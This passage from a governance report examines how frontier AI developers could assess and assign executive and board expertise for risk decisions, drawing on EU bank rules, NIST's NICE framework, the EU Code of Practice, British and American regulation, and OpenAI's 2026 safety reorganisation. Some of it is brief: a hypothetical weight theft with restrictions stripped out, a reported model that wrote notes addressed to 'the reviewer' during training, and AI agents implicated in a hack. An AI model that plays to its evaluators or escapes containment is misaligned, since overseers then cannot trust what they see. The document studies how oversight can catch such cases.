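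In a hypothetical case, criminals gain control of an engineer's laptop. The engineer's account has permanent access to the weights of an unreleased model, so the criminals copy them over a weekend. They then retrain the model to remove its restrictions and use it to attack hospitals. At least four decisions could interrupt this sequence or limit the damage.

| Decision | Who would usually take it | Competence it needs |
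|---|---|---|
| How many accounts keep permanent access to the weights | Head of security | Judging which attackers would get past the remaining controls |
| Whether to start training before a planned security upgrade is ready | Chief executive or head of research | Seeing how much more attractive the new model will be to thieves, and whether today's defences could stop them |
| Whether to disconnect the computing cluster when odd traffic appears on a Saturday night | Executive on call | Acting on network evidence before it is conclusive |
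| Whether to report the theft, to whom and how soon | General counsel | Recognising a reportable breach from an engineer's first notes |

The second decision is the easiest to overlook because it looks like a scheduling matter. The chief executive makes it, so a company that assessed only its head of security would miss it, even though it may do more to expose the weights than anything the security team does that month.

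In the fourth step, the company should describe competence as something a person can do, such as "can tell from a security briefing whether a criminal gang could copy the weights." An assessor could test this by giving the executive a briefing, whereas "knows cybersecurity" is too vague to check.

Competence and authority must belong to the same person, or to two people who can reach each other quickly. The requirement is not met by an engineer who recognises the theft at midnight but needs permission to disconnect the cluster, or by an executive who has the authority to disconnect it but must wait for someone to explain the traffic.

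Campos and colleagues propose a risk owner who is personally responsible for managing a particular risk. That would help, but the owner would still depend on three or four other people whose decisions affect the outcome, so the company needs to assess them as well. Campos and colleagues also note that a developer can do its risk modelling before the final training run, since the work doesn't require the finished model. The company can draw up the list of decisions and competences at that stage too. If it waits for test results, it will discover what expertise it lacks when it needs that expertise immediately.

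### How European banks assess their managers collectively

EU bank regulators have required a version of this exercise for years. Joint guidelines from the EU's securities markets and banking authorities (ESMA and EBA, 2026) cover the suitability of the people who run banks and investment firms, both individually and as a group. The authorities trace the rules to the financial crisis, when boards that failed to oversee and challenge their executives contributed to excessive risk-taking and to the failure of some firms.

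The guidelines include a skills matrix template for assessing the group, which the EBA publishes as a spreadsheet. Each row shows one person's areas of competence, and each column shows whether anyone covers a given area. Every row can look impressive while one column is almost empty, and interviewing people separately would probably not reveal that gap.

The current edition has applied since the end of 2021. The two authorities consulted on a revision from February to May 2026, and the EBA's website still listed the 2021 edition as in force in July. The draft keeps the matrix and, according to Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA and the EBA consult on draft suitability Guidelines under CRD6* (2026), strengthens expectations about digital risks, including AI.

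Under ESMA and EBA's *Draft joint guidelines on the assessment of the suitability of members* (2026), a bank's management body, which includes executives as well as supervising directors, must at all times have enough collective knowledge, skill and experience to understand the bank's activities and main risks. Each member must also have an appropriate understanding of areas that someone else runs, so a team in which only one person understands a risk would fall short. Frontier developers would do well to copy this rule, since a chief executive who can't follow the head of security's warning may overrule it.

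The authorities also consider what people do, not just their job titles. The draft treats the chief executive as part of the management body even where company law does not, and includes others who effectively direct the business. Legal 500's *CRD VI* (2026) explains that new EU banking law extends suitability checks to "key function holders", before and after their appointment. These include the chief financial officer and the heads of internal control functions such as risk management. At a frontier developer, the closest equivalents would be the people who run evaluations and security, whether or not they sit on the executive team.

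The 2026 draft ties the assessment to a second document. Banks must write a statement of roles and duties for each executive and map all the relevant duties. The EBA's separate final guidelines on internal governance contain the detailed rules for the map. According to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026), the map should enable a firm to identify gaps between its roles and its activities. Management must approve the map and keep it up to date. The EBA dropped a detailed list of minimum contents after complaints that the draft governance guidelines were too prescriptive, so firms have more freedom over the map's format.

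The map reveals duties that appear in nobody's statement, but only the matrix reveals when a duty belongs to someone who doesn't understand it. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI set out which teams must join an incident response and who may pause a run. A map can record these assignments, but OpenAI would need a matrix to find out whether those people could recognise a dangerous run.

Banks must redo the collective assessment when members join, leave or change position, and when the business model, strategy, structure or risk appetite changes materially, but the authorities tell them to concentrate on what has changed. For a frontier developer, a much more capable model or a new kind of product would be a comparable change, even if the executive team stayed the same. Because major releases are less than four months apart, a full reassessment for each one would be a heavy burden, but reviewing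 only the affected columns would not be.

Banking is easier in one respect, because accounting and credit risk have long-established qualifications and assessors broadly agree on what a competent finance director knows. Researchers still disagree about the basics of alignment, so two qualified assessors might rate the same executive quite differently.

### Breaking cyber work into tasks, knowledge and skills

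A column headed "security" is too broad to show whether an executive could decide to disconnect a cluster. The NICE framework, which the American standards agency NIST maintains, offers a way to divide it. NIST (2025) uses short statements to describe the tasks in cybersecurity work and the knowledge and skills they require. It combines these statements into work roles, such as insider threat analysis, and broader competency areas.

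The March 2025 edition contained 942 tasks, 631 knowledge statements and 538 skills for 41 work roles. According to NIST (2026), the authoritative edition is now version 2.2.0, from April 2026. It adds a role for managing cybersecurity supply chain risks.

A developer could write statements of this kind for its executives. For the Saturday-night decision in the invented theft, they might read:

- Task: decide whether to disconnect a computing cluster on incomplete evidence.
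- Knowledge: where the company keeps its weights, what normal traffic looks like, and what a shutdown would cost.
- Skill: weigh conflicting reports within minutes and give a clear order.

These are invented examples in NIST's format. The division is useful because the remedies differ. An afternoon's briefing can teach an executive where the weights are, but giving a clear order on conflicting evidence takes practice. The division also keeps a company from asking too much of the executive. Analysing the traffic is somebody else's task, so requiring the executive to know how would narrow the choice of candidates for no benefit.

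NIST's *NICE Framework Change Logs* show that a catalogue like this needs frequent maintenance. NIST issued four versions between March 2024 and April 2026 and revised the competency area for AI security in December 2025. In March 2025 it also removed two categories, Cyberspace Effects and Cyberspace Intelligence, which roughly cover military and intelligence operations in computer networks. Their roles now appear in a separate Department of Defense framework. A frontier developer has to judge whether its model could help an attacker, and a list copied only from the NICE catalogue would probably cover defensive expertise well but include too little offensive expertise for that task.

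The framework covers only cybersecurity, so a developer would have to write its own statements for alignment or biological evaluation. It should probably write a few dozen for its executives, which an assessor could check properly. If there were thousands, as in NIST's catalogue, everybody would be tempted to treat the assessment as a formality.

### Three developers with different needs

The level of expertise required in each area depends heavily on what a company can still undo after a bad decision. Three simplified profiles illustrate this.

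An open-weight developer publishes its model weights for anyone to download. Afterwards it can't recall the copies, monitor how people use them or add a filter, and users can retrain the model to remove its restrictions. Most of the risk therefore depends on the decision to publish. The people making that decision need to be very good at interpreting evaluations and to ask what a skilled attacker could get from the model after modifying it. Security against theft matters a great deal before publication but hardly matters for that model afterwards.

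A mass-market chatbot company keeps its weights and can restrict or withdraw a model within hours. Its difficulty is scale, because a failure that occurs once in a million conversations will happen a hundred times a day if the company handles a hundred million conversations daily. Its executives need to be strong on safeguards and on monitoring use. They also need more expertise than executives at the other two companies in manipulation, because so many people talk to the same model, and in the law of the many countries where its users live. They can be somewhat less certain before release, provided they can detect a problem quickly and will act on it.

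The third developer sells little and uses its models mainly for its own research, where they write code and run experiments. Its critical decision is what to let a model do inside the company: which systems it can change, whether it can reach the internet, and who reads its work. This developer needs the highest levels of expertise in alignment and containment. Executives who had spent years making a consumer product safe could be badly unprepared, because their experience would be with dangerous users, not with a model that misbehaves when no user is involved.

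Large developers may fit two or all three of these descriptions. For each area, they should then take the highest level that any part of the business requires, because averaging the requirements would leave the most dangerous part with too little expertise.

### Scoring a fictional company

A company needs a scale to compare gaps. The illustrative levels below, from 0 to 4, describe what an executive can do in a given area.

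| Level | What the executive can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Has no working knowledge of the area |
| 1 | Can follow a briefing and knows the main terms |
| 2 | Can ask useful questions and notice an obvious omission |
| 3 | Can find a flaw in a specialist's analysis and make a sound decision in a familiar situation |
| 4 | Can make a sound decision in a new situation, where specialists disagree or no settled practice exists |

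The company then gives each area a required level, a held level, and a weight from 1 to 5 for how likely and grave the risk is. Two formulas do the rest:

gap = max(0, required level − held level)

priority = risk weight × gap

The "max" stops the gap from falling below zero. Without it, an executive who exceeded the biology requirement would have a negative gap. When the company added up its gaps, this would cancel out part of a shortage in security, even though expertise in biology doesn't help anyone contain a model.

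The held level is the highest level of expertise among the people with authority over the decision. A team average would be misleading, because one executive at level 4 and three at level 0 have the same average as four at level 1, but only the first team has someone who can make a hard decision.

Consider a fictional developer with six areas.

| Area | Weight | Required | Held | Gap | Priority |
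|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment and weight security | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Incident law | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Cyber evaluation | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Biological evaluation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Containment ranks first, with a priority of 10. The company requires level 4 expertise in containment because human and AI attackers keep finding new methods, so past practice is a poor guide. Its best-placed executive can ask good questions but would struggle to tell whether the security team's answers were right.

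Incident law has a lower weight than cyber evaluation but ranks just above it, because the company is two levels short of the required expertise. The held level of 1 means only that nobody with authority over incident reports could say much about them without help. The company's general counsel may still be an excellent commercial lawyer.

A company should set the required expertise levels and their weights before it rates its executives. If it rates them first, whoever sets the requirements will know which ones would embarrass a colleague, and that knowledge can bias the choice. The executives being assessed should not have the final say on the levels or the weights.

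### Testing the result

A table of whole numbers looks more certain than the judgements behind it. The company should change the inputs and see which conclusions survive.

The weight of 3 for incident law is open to challenge. A company whose agents work on the open internet might have to notify dozens of victims in several countries, as OpenAI did, and a misleading answer to the European Commission can bring a fine. A weight of 4 would raise incident law's priority from 6 to 8 and keep it second, while a weight of 5 would raise it to 10 and tie it with containment. The current priority of 6 may well be too low, even if the company hasn't settled the exact weight.

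The table doesn't show which gaps would open if an executive left. Alignment has no gap in the table, but suppose that only one executive is at level 3 and the next best is at level 1. Alignment is then a single-person dependency, an area in which only one person meets the required level. If that person resigns, the gap becomes 2 and the priority rises to 10, the same as containment. A simple remedy is to add a column for the second-best executive's level in each area and recalculate the priority using that level.

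Averages hide both problems. Across the six areas, the average required level is 3 and the average held level is about 2.2, so the average shortfall is 0.8 of a level, which seems small enough to fix with a training course. This figure doesn't change when the weight of incident law rises. When the alignment executive leaves, it rises only to about 1.2, even though the company has lost the one person who could judge a risk of the highest weight.

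Misrating an executive by a single level can also change which post the company tries to fill first. If the security executive is really at level 3, the priority for containment falls from 10 to 5 and incident law takes first place. If the executive who oversees cyber evaluation is really at level 1, the priority for that area rises from 5 to 10.

A deeper problem is that the levels are ranks. Level 4 is better than level 2, but not necessarily twice as good, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. If the step from level 1 to level 2 were three times as hard as each of the others, the five levels would be worth 0, 1, 4, 5 and 6 points. The ranking of every executive would stay the same, but incident law would score 12 and containment 10, so the top two would change places.

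Containment ranks above cyber evaluation whatever points the company assigns to the levels, because the two have the same weight and the same held level but containment has the higher requirement. The list of areas with a gap doesn't depend on the points either. Given its ratings, the company can be fairly confident that it has three gaps and that containment is more pressing than cyber evaluation. The rank of incident law does depend on the points, so the managers should discuss it openly instead of relying on the spreadsheet.

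The weights are also ranks, so a risk of weight 5 could easily be a thousand times worse than one of weight 1. Campos and colleagues would prefer developers to state their risk tolerance as probability times severity over a period of time, which makes sense to multiply because these are quantities with units. They accept that developers can't yet do this for every risk, and suggest that for now they set a probability limit on a described scenario, such as a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A company could base its weights on such estimates, but it would still have no natural unit for competence.

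The same executives can also suit one business and not another. If the fictional company decides to publish its weights, it can't take the model back, so it raises the required level to 4 for both cyber and biological evaluation. It lowers both the weight and the required level for containment and weight security to 3. The most urgent gap moves to cyber evaluation, at 10, even though the executives haven't changed. Incident law stays at 6, biological evaluation rises from 0 to 4, and containment falls to 3.

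### Evidence of what an executive can do

Changing a single held level can reorder the results, so the company needs good reasons for each one. ESMA and EBA tell banks to consider a person's education, training and experience in earlier posts, and the knowledge and skills they have shown through their conduct. For the decisions at a frontier developer, five sources of evidence are practical, and each has its own bias.

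CVs are easy to collect and verify, but they favour people from old, prestigious fields, where careers are long and titles are familiar. Alignment is a young field, so a very good researcher may have a short CV. A line such as "led the security programme" also doesn't show whether the person made the hard decisions or hired a firm to make them. The experience listed can be outdated too. Ten years of running network security is real experience, but most of it came before anyone had to contain an AI agent. A CV can support a level of 1 or 2, but it can't establish that someone would find the flaw in an analysis, which level 3 requires.

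Executives can rate themselves across a whole matrix in a day, so self-ratings make a reasonable first draft. Their main weakness is that people who know little about a subject may overrate themselves because they do not know what they are missing, while experts may underrate themselves because they know how much is unsettled. Executives might also rate themselves high to keep a responsibility or low to avoid blame for it. Low ratings are usually more credible than high ones, so if a general counsel reports level 1 in incident law, the company can start looking for help without further proof.

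Interviews let an assessor follow someone's reasoning. An interviewer might describe a dangerous task that a model failed in all 50 attempts and ask what would make the executive doubt the result. A good answer would mention the small sample and the risk of under-elicitation. But interviews favour fluent, confident people, and a plausible answer will satisfy an interviewer who doesn't know the subject. Interviewers may also prefer executives who resemble them. A company can reduce these biases by having a specialist write the questions, asking every executive the same ones, and having two people score the answers separately before they discuss them.

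Past decisions are closer to the real work, but assessors tend to judge them by how they turned out. OpenAI's response to its compromised software service on 5 July 2026, for example, looks poor mainly because of the Hugging Face breach a week later. Assessors may also fail to credit decisions that prevented a disaster. Anthropic's decision to throw away three days of training may have prevented something serious, but nobody will know whether it did. Assessors should work from the records that people had at the time, with the outcome removed if possible, and judge whether the reasoning was sound. Even then, an executive may have made only two or three relevant decisions, usually with colleagues.

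In an exercise, executives handle a simulated incident, such as the invented weight theft. For the theft, the facilitator first reports unusual traffic on a Saturday night. Ten minutes later, an engineer says it is probably a backup. Then a second engineer finds that the traffic comes from a machine that stores weights. Observers note when the executives disconnect the cluster, whom they call, and whether anyone thinks of the reporting deadlines. The observers then compare their notes with a list of expected actions that specialists wrote beforehand.

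Of the five, only exercises test competence and authority together. If an executive orders the shutdown and the staff aren't sure they are allowed to obey, the company has found a fault that no CV or interview would reveal. Exercises are therefore probably the best evidence for levels 3 and 4.

Exercises have their own biases. Participants know that something is about to happen, so they are more alert than on an ordinary weekend. They also don't face the consequences of stopping a real training run, which might cost millions and anger the chief executive. Designers tend to choose incidents they already understand, often the last one in the news. Executives who think fast and speak first may look better than careful colleagues. Some exercises should turn out to be false alarms, because if every one ends in a real attack, executives will learn to always shut everything down.

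A sensible rule would be to require two kinds of evidence for any rating of 3 or 4, at least one of them from a past decision or an exercise. If the two conflict, the company should use the lower level until it has resolved the difference. Suppose the fictional company's head of security rates himself at 3 and his CV supports this, but during an exercise he twice fails to ask where the weights are. The cautious choice is to record a 2 and run another exercise with a different scenario, because recording a 3 would halve the priority of the company's largest gap.

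The company can save effort where an error would make little difference. If it has overrated its expertise in manipulation by one level, the true priority is only 2, so a CV and a short interview may be enough. Internal auditors already ration their time in a similar way. Gomez and colleagues explain that auditors can base their priorities on the organisation's risk profile instead of rotating through its departments in a fixed order.

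Ratings also go out of date at different speeds. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's behaviour to expire quickly, as attackers find new ways round its restrictions, and assurance about governance to last much longer. Executives' knowledge probably follows the same pattern. A rating in cyber evaluation may need renewing with each major model, while one in incident law can last until the law changes or the company enters a new country.

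## Assigning risk responsibilities to executives

A high rating in a skills matrix is of little use unless the person who holds it is also responsible for the decision. In the hypothetical theft of model weights, somebody had to be responsible for the choice to start training before the security upgrade was ready, and somebody else had to be free to object. The EU Code of Practice divides such responsibilities among executives in some detail but barely specifies how competent they must be. British financial regulators and the American aviation authority set competence requirements for named posts.

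### Four responsibilities on five levels

In Measure 8.1 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues define four responsibilities for systemic risk and describe a model arrangement for allocating them.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
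| Ownership | Managing the risks, the safeguards and the response to serious incidents | Suitable executives who also run research, product development or other core business |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking on them and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run that core business |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

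Risk responsibilities span five levels of the organisation: the board, the executives, the operational teams below them, internal auditors and external auditors. Internal and external auditors are included only "if available". Executives who own a risk delegate parts of it to managers of particular research lines or products, and in a complex company those managers may delegate further.

When a developer is deciding whether to start training a model early, for example, the head of research owns the decision and answers for its consequences, including the response if someone breaks in to steal the weights. A chief risk officer assesses how much more exposed the weights will be. The board's risk committee checks that the company followed its process and asks about any disagreement. Some months later, the head of internal audit checks whether the assessment came before the decision or was written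 afterwards to justify it.

The model arrangement is optional. A signatory that follows it, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. One that departs from it must still define clear responsibilities at all levels, and would presumably have to persuade the AI Office that its own scheme is good enough. At small and mid-sized companies, a single board member can handle oversight. An executive must still support and monitor the work, but the Code does not repeat the ban on that executive running research.

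The Code addresses executives' expertise in two places. It requires the executives who own risks to be "suitable", a term it doesn't define, and Measure 8.2 requires the company to give everyone with a responsibility appropriate staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge". The description of the monitoring executive omits the word "suitable", so the model arrangement, read literally, would allow an independent monitor who can't understand an evaluation report. The AI Office could object that this defeats the purpose, since the same executive is responsible for conducting risk assessments, but the company could cite the Code's wording in its defence.

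### Why the monitor may not run research

At larger signatories, the monitoring executive must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk. A head of research is credited for the models the company releases and blamed for the ones it delays, so even an honest one will tend to give their own model the benefit of the doubt. Measure 8.3 similarly lists, among its signs of a healthy risk culture, that risk staff have enough independence, and the right incentives, to discourage excessive risk-taking.

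An executive who monitors risk independently of the research teams is further from the work. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff caught a model addressing notes to "the reviewer" because they were reading what it wrote during training. An executive who received only a monthly summary would have missed this. The people who run research also control what the monitoring executive sees, and the executive can't ask for logs they don't know exist.

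Being close to the work can also mislead people, as it may have when OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. People who work with such tests every day get used to odd behaviour in them, and an outsider might have been more alarmed. One case can't settle whether closeness or distance is the greater danger, and the Code sensibly requires both an owner close to the work and a monitor at a distance from it.

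A company can make up for some of what the monitor lacks by providing the resources the risk's owner has: a few technical staff who report to nobody in research, the raw transcripts as well as the summaries, computing power to repeat a test, and the right to go to the board directly. It could also appoint a former research leader as monitor, who would know where results go wrong and no longer have a launch to defend, but would need to update that knowledge regularly.

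### What six developers have put in writing

Anthropic created a post for managing these risks, the Responsible Scaling Officer. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the post dates from the company's first safety framework in 2023 and remained in later editions up to version 2.2. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to maintaining the post. The officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions, oversees the resources for the policy, receives reports of non-compliance and takes serious ones to the board.

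The post gives one person a good deal of authority. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Few people could be better placed to understand the models. But someone who holds both posts can only own risks under the Code, not serve as the independent monitor, so Anthropic would need another executive for that. The company has since rewritten the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4 and in effect since 8 July, has a section on governance.

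OpenAI relies more on a committee. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets up a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company, which recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these experts' recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The scheme works only if the executives can tell a weak recommendation from a strong one.

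OpenAI's newer *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model may move from research to use by employees and then to outside customers. The advisory group "may" review the resulting determinations, so some could go ahead without its review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company's practices align with the Code and California law, also has a section on who is responsible for what.

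The other four developers were less specific about individuals in the frameworks they published in 2025. In the February edition of its framework, Google DeepMind sent plans for dealing with a dangerous capability to corporate councils, including an AGI Safety Council. Meta left the review to senior decision-makers. Microsoft gave the final decision on deployment to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. xAI said it intended to appoint risk owners for separate fields such as weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control.

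xAI's plan would be the easiest to match with expertise, because an assessor could test each owner on one subject. An intention to appoint owners isn't the same as having them, though, and the title of risk owner doesn't establish that the person could stop a launch. A council makes matching harder. Its members may cover every field between them, yet when the biologist and the security chief disagree, the outcome depends on whoever has the last word.

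In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the French non-profit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, one of which is a dedicated executive risk officer. The median score on that criterion was 0%. Anthropic received 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each received 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail.

The median score across all the governance criteria was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%. That 55-point gap was the widest of the four areas in the study. It is also the most encouraging result, because it means companies have already written down most of what their peers lack. The scorers suggest the gap may be widest here because governance can borrow from older industries, while the analysis of AI risks still needs new methods.

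These scores rate documents, and SaferAI acknowledges that written commitments may not reflect what a company does. It also acknowledges that it checked whether commitments exist, not how good they are, and that scoring involves judgement. A company could have an excellent risk officer whom its framework never mentions. Conversely, Cohere got some credit for a risk officer but had the lowest overall score of the twelve, at 8%. The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic has completely rewritten its framework, and OpenAI's May document covers the subject on which most frameworks were thin, so neither company's governance score is a reliable guide to its present commitments.

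### OpenAI's reorganisation in July and August 2026

In *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen (2026) reported on 11 July that Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety at OpenAI, was leaving and that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Wired, named that executive as Mia Glaese. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety and reported to Glaese.

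OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face hack only later that month, so this change of leadership can't have been a response to it.

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July (summarized in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and worked on ways to contain them. Its head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February. He stayed at OpenAI and moved to the risks of AI that improves itself, according to *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, a report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos. Adnkronos also reports that OpenAI had earlier dissolved three other groups concerned with long-term risks: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

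OpenAI denied the central claim. A spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) shows that OpenAI gave the same statement to a second outlet. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

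| Question | Press reports | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Preparedness team still exist? | No, it ended in late July | Yes |
| Who handles biological and cyber risks? | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by subject | A research leader for each subject |
| Who is above them? | Jain, as interim head of safety since July | Jain, as head of safety |
| Whom does Jain report to? | Glaese, who runs research and safety | Not addressed |

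Both sides describe specialists who each lead on a subject, and they differ only over whether a team still connects them. Because "team" is a loose term, both could be describing the same organisation chart. For example, OpenAI might call three people who share a manager and a weekly meeting a team, while a former member might see them as what is left of one.

It would be more useful to ask what staff Jain has for work that spans the subjects. If she has analysts who compare the evidence on all of them, much of the old team's function remains. If she has only the three leads, she probably has to do that work herself.

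The public statement also left some subjects unassigned. Of the Code's four specified risks, it clearly covered cyber offence and most of the CBRN category. Self-improvement overlaps with loss of control but isn't the same thing, and nobody's title mentioned manipulation. OpenAI's May framework sets risk tiers for both loss of control and manipulation. The statement was only a two-sentence reply to a journalist, so these risks may still have owners, and an assessor should start by asking whether they do.

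### How the structure fits Measure 8.1

Glaese's job, as reported in July, fits the Code's description of a risk owner well, because she runs the research that produces the risk and has authority over safety work. Those responsibilities also rule her out as the independent monitor.

Jain is the more likely candidate, since nothing in the reports suggests that she runs research or product development. The Code requires the monitor to be a member of the "management body in its executive function", meaning the group that sets strategy and runs the company day to day. It is unclear whether a head of safety at OpenAI belongs to that group. But one of the Code's examples is a vice president for the safety and security framework, so the monitor apparently doesn't have to be as senior as the chief financial officer.

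The harder problem is her reporting line. Measure 8.1 bars the monitor from being responsible for research but not from reporting to the person who is, so the arrangement could comply with the measure's wording. But a monitor whose boss runs research is in a weak position, whoever the two people are, because she has to challenge the person who sets her pay and decides how long she keeps the job.

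The reports don't establish a breach, because OpenAI may have another executive who does this monitoring, perhaps in its legal or risk departments, and the model arrangement is only one way to comply. But they show that a company can have an experienced safety leader and still leave it unclear whether anyone independent is checking on research.

### One central team or several subject leads

Constantin thought the main drawback of the change was that "no single team now holds the whole picture". A central team can apply the same standard to every risk, so a "High" rating in biology means roughly what it means in cybersecurity. It can also notice when two risks combine, as they did in the Hugging Face hack.

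Subject leads have deeper expertise than a central team. A biologist who works among biologists hears early about new methods and will spot a poor test. A central team of a dozen people covering six subjects has perhaps two for each, and may end up passing along other people's judgements. Subject leads are also easier to recruit, because a company can find an excellent virologist and an excellent security researcher far more easily than one person who is both.

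The events of May to July 2026 offer some evidence, but it doesn't clearly favour either side. OpenAI's failure to put the early warnings together would be a stronger argument for a central team if the company hadn't already had one. Having that team evidently didn't ensure that warnings reached it. Chen noted in July that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, and according to the Financial Times the team lasted until the end of that month.

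For a company with several severe risks, a mixture of subject leads and one person above them is probably best. Each lead would need level 4 in their own field, on the 0-to-4 scale from the fictional company's assessment. The person above them would need about level 3 in most fields, enough to find a flaw in each lead's analysis. That person would also need a small staff whose only job is to look for combinations of risks. Before each major decision, one named person would write and sign a joint assessment.

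This probably makes the company dependent on one person, the head of safety. At OpenAI, that post changed hands in July. David Robinson, another senior member of the safety staff, who had worked on the public reports about its models, left in October, according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*. The head of safety needs a deputy who could take over the joint assessment immediately. The rules may also change again, because OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

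### Named managers in British finance

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in March 2016 because regulators had found it hard to penalise senior bankers after the financial crisis. The bankers could say that a decision had been collective or that nobody had told them about the problem. Britain extended the regime to insurers in 2018 and to most other financial firms in 2019.

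The regime lists senior functions, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and head of internal audit. Before anyone takes up one of these posts, the firm must satisfy itself that the person is fit and proper, and a regulator must approve the appointment. Fitness covers honesty, financial soundness, and competence and capability. The firm then files a statement of what the manager is responsible for. If the firm later breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, provided it can show that they did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken.

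Certified staff rank below the senior managers and hold jobs in which they could do significant harm to the firm or its customers. The firm must certify at least once a year that each of them is fit for the job, but they don't need approval from regulators.

A case from TSB, a British bank, shows how this applies to technical expertise. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer system, and many customers then had trouble getting into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. His technology background suited the post, but the regulator found that he had not done enough to make sure the main supplier was ready and had relied too readily on its assurances. Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing partner about internet access was much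 the same kind of mistake.

The evidence on the regime's wider effects is positive but weak. The Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, and a large majority of the firms it surveyed reported better behaviour and clearer accountability. However, the firms had a reason to answer favourably, because their own regulator was asking about its own policy. All British banks also entered the regime at the same time, so there is no similar group outside it to compare them with. Regulators have fined few senior managers, which might mean that the threat of a fine deters misconduct or that cases are hard to prove.

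The regime also has drawbacks. Regulators have had up to three months to decide on an application. A frontier developer that released a major model every 110 days could go through most of a development cycle while waiting for approval of a new head of security, though the British rules let a firm cover an unexpected absence for up to 12 weeks without approval. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed making the regime faster and less burdensome. Personal liability may also put off good candidates, especially in a young field where specialists disagree about what counts as reasonable steps.

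### Required posts at American airlines

American aviation law is more prescriptive. Section 119.65 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an airline that flies large scheduled passenger aircraft to employ qualified people full time in five posts or their equivalents: director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector. Each must understand the safety standards, regulations and airline's manuals as far as their duties require.

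Section 119.67 sets minimum qualifications for four of them. A director of operations must hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade of pilot's licence, and have at least three years of recent managerial experience controlling the operation of large aircraft. First-time directors also need three recent years as a captain. A director of maintenance must be a licensed mechanic. The chief inspector, who oversees the checks on other mechanics' work, must have held a mechanic's licence for at least three years.

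No such list exists for the director of safety, who only has to meet the general requirement of suitable training, experience and expertise. Aviation regulators could write precise conditions for pilots and mechanics because those professions already had licences, but safety management had no equivalent. Most posts at a frontier developer are in the same position, since no licence exists for judging whether a model is trying to deceive its testers.

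The Federal Aviation Administration can make two exceptions to the rules. It can accept fewer or different posts if the airline shows that it can operate just as safely, and it can accept a candidate who lacks the listed experience but has comparable experience. A developer that adopted similar rules would need both exceptions, or it would exclude talented alignment researchers with short CVs.

Another US aviation rule, Section 121.365, requires an airline to separate the people who carry out its most critical inspections from those who do the maintenance work, but only below the executive who has overall responsibility for both. American airlines may therefore put one person in charge of maintenance and inspection, much as OpenAI reportedly put one person in charge of research and safety. The comparison only partly supports OpenAI's arrangement, because an aircraft inspector approves or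 rejects a part by checking it against a written tolerance. The head of safety at an AI company often has no such number to cite, so her superior can more easily talk her out of an objection.

For now, the British method of judging candidates one by one seems better suited to AI than fixed qualifications, because researchers don't agree on what those should be. But a developer or regulator could immediately copy the rule that an airline must list the holders of required posts in its manual and notify the aviation authority within 10 days of any change or vacancy. The EU Code comes close. Signatories must describe in their framework how they allocate responsibility and send the AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days of confirming it, but Measure 8.1 sets no deadline for reporting a vacancy. Under the airline rule, OpenAI would have had to tell its regulator in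 July that the head of safety was leaving and who was covering the post, a month before a newspaper report prompted it to describe the new arrangement.

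## Expertise on the board

If the head of research overrules the head of safety, only the chief executive and the board can reverse the decision. Directors often hear of such a dispute from the executives themselves, in a paper for the next board meeting. Directors need enough knowledge to notice what the paper leaves out and enough authority to act on the omission.

### What directors need in order to question executives

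A safety leader hires researchers, decides which experiments get computing time and looks at results every day. A director does none of this. Before a release, she may get a long summary and a few hours to read it, and she has to decide how much to trust the people who wrote it.

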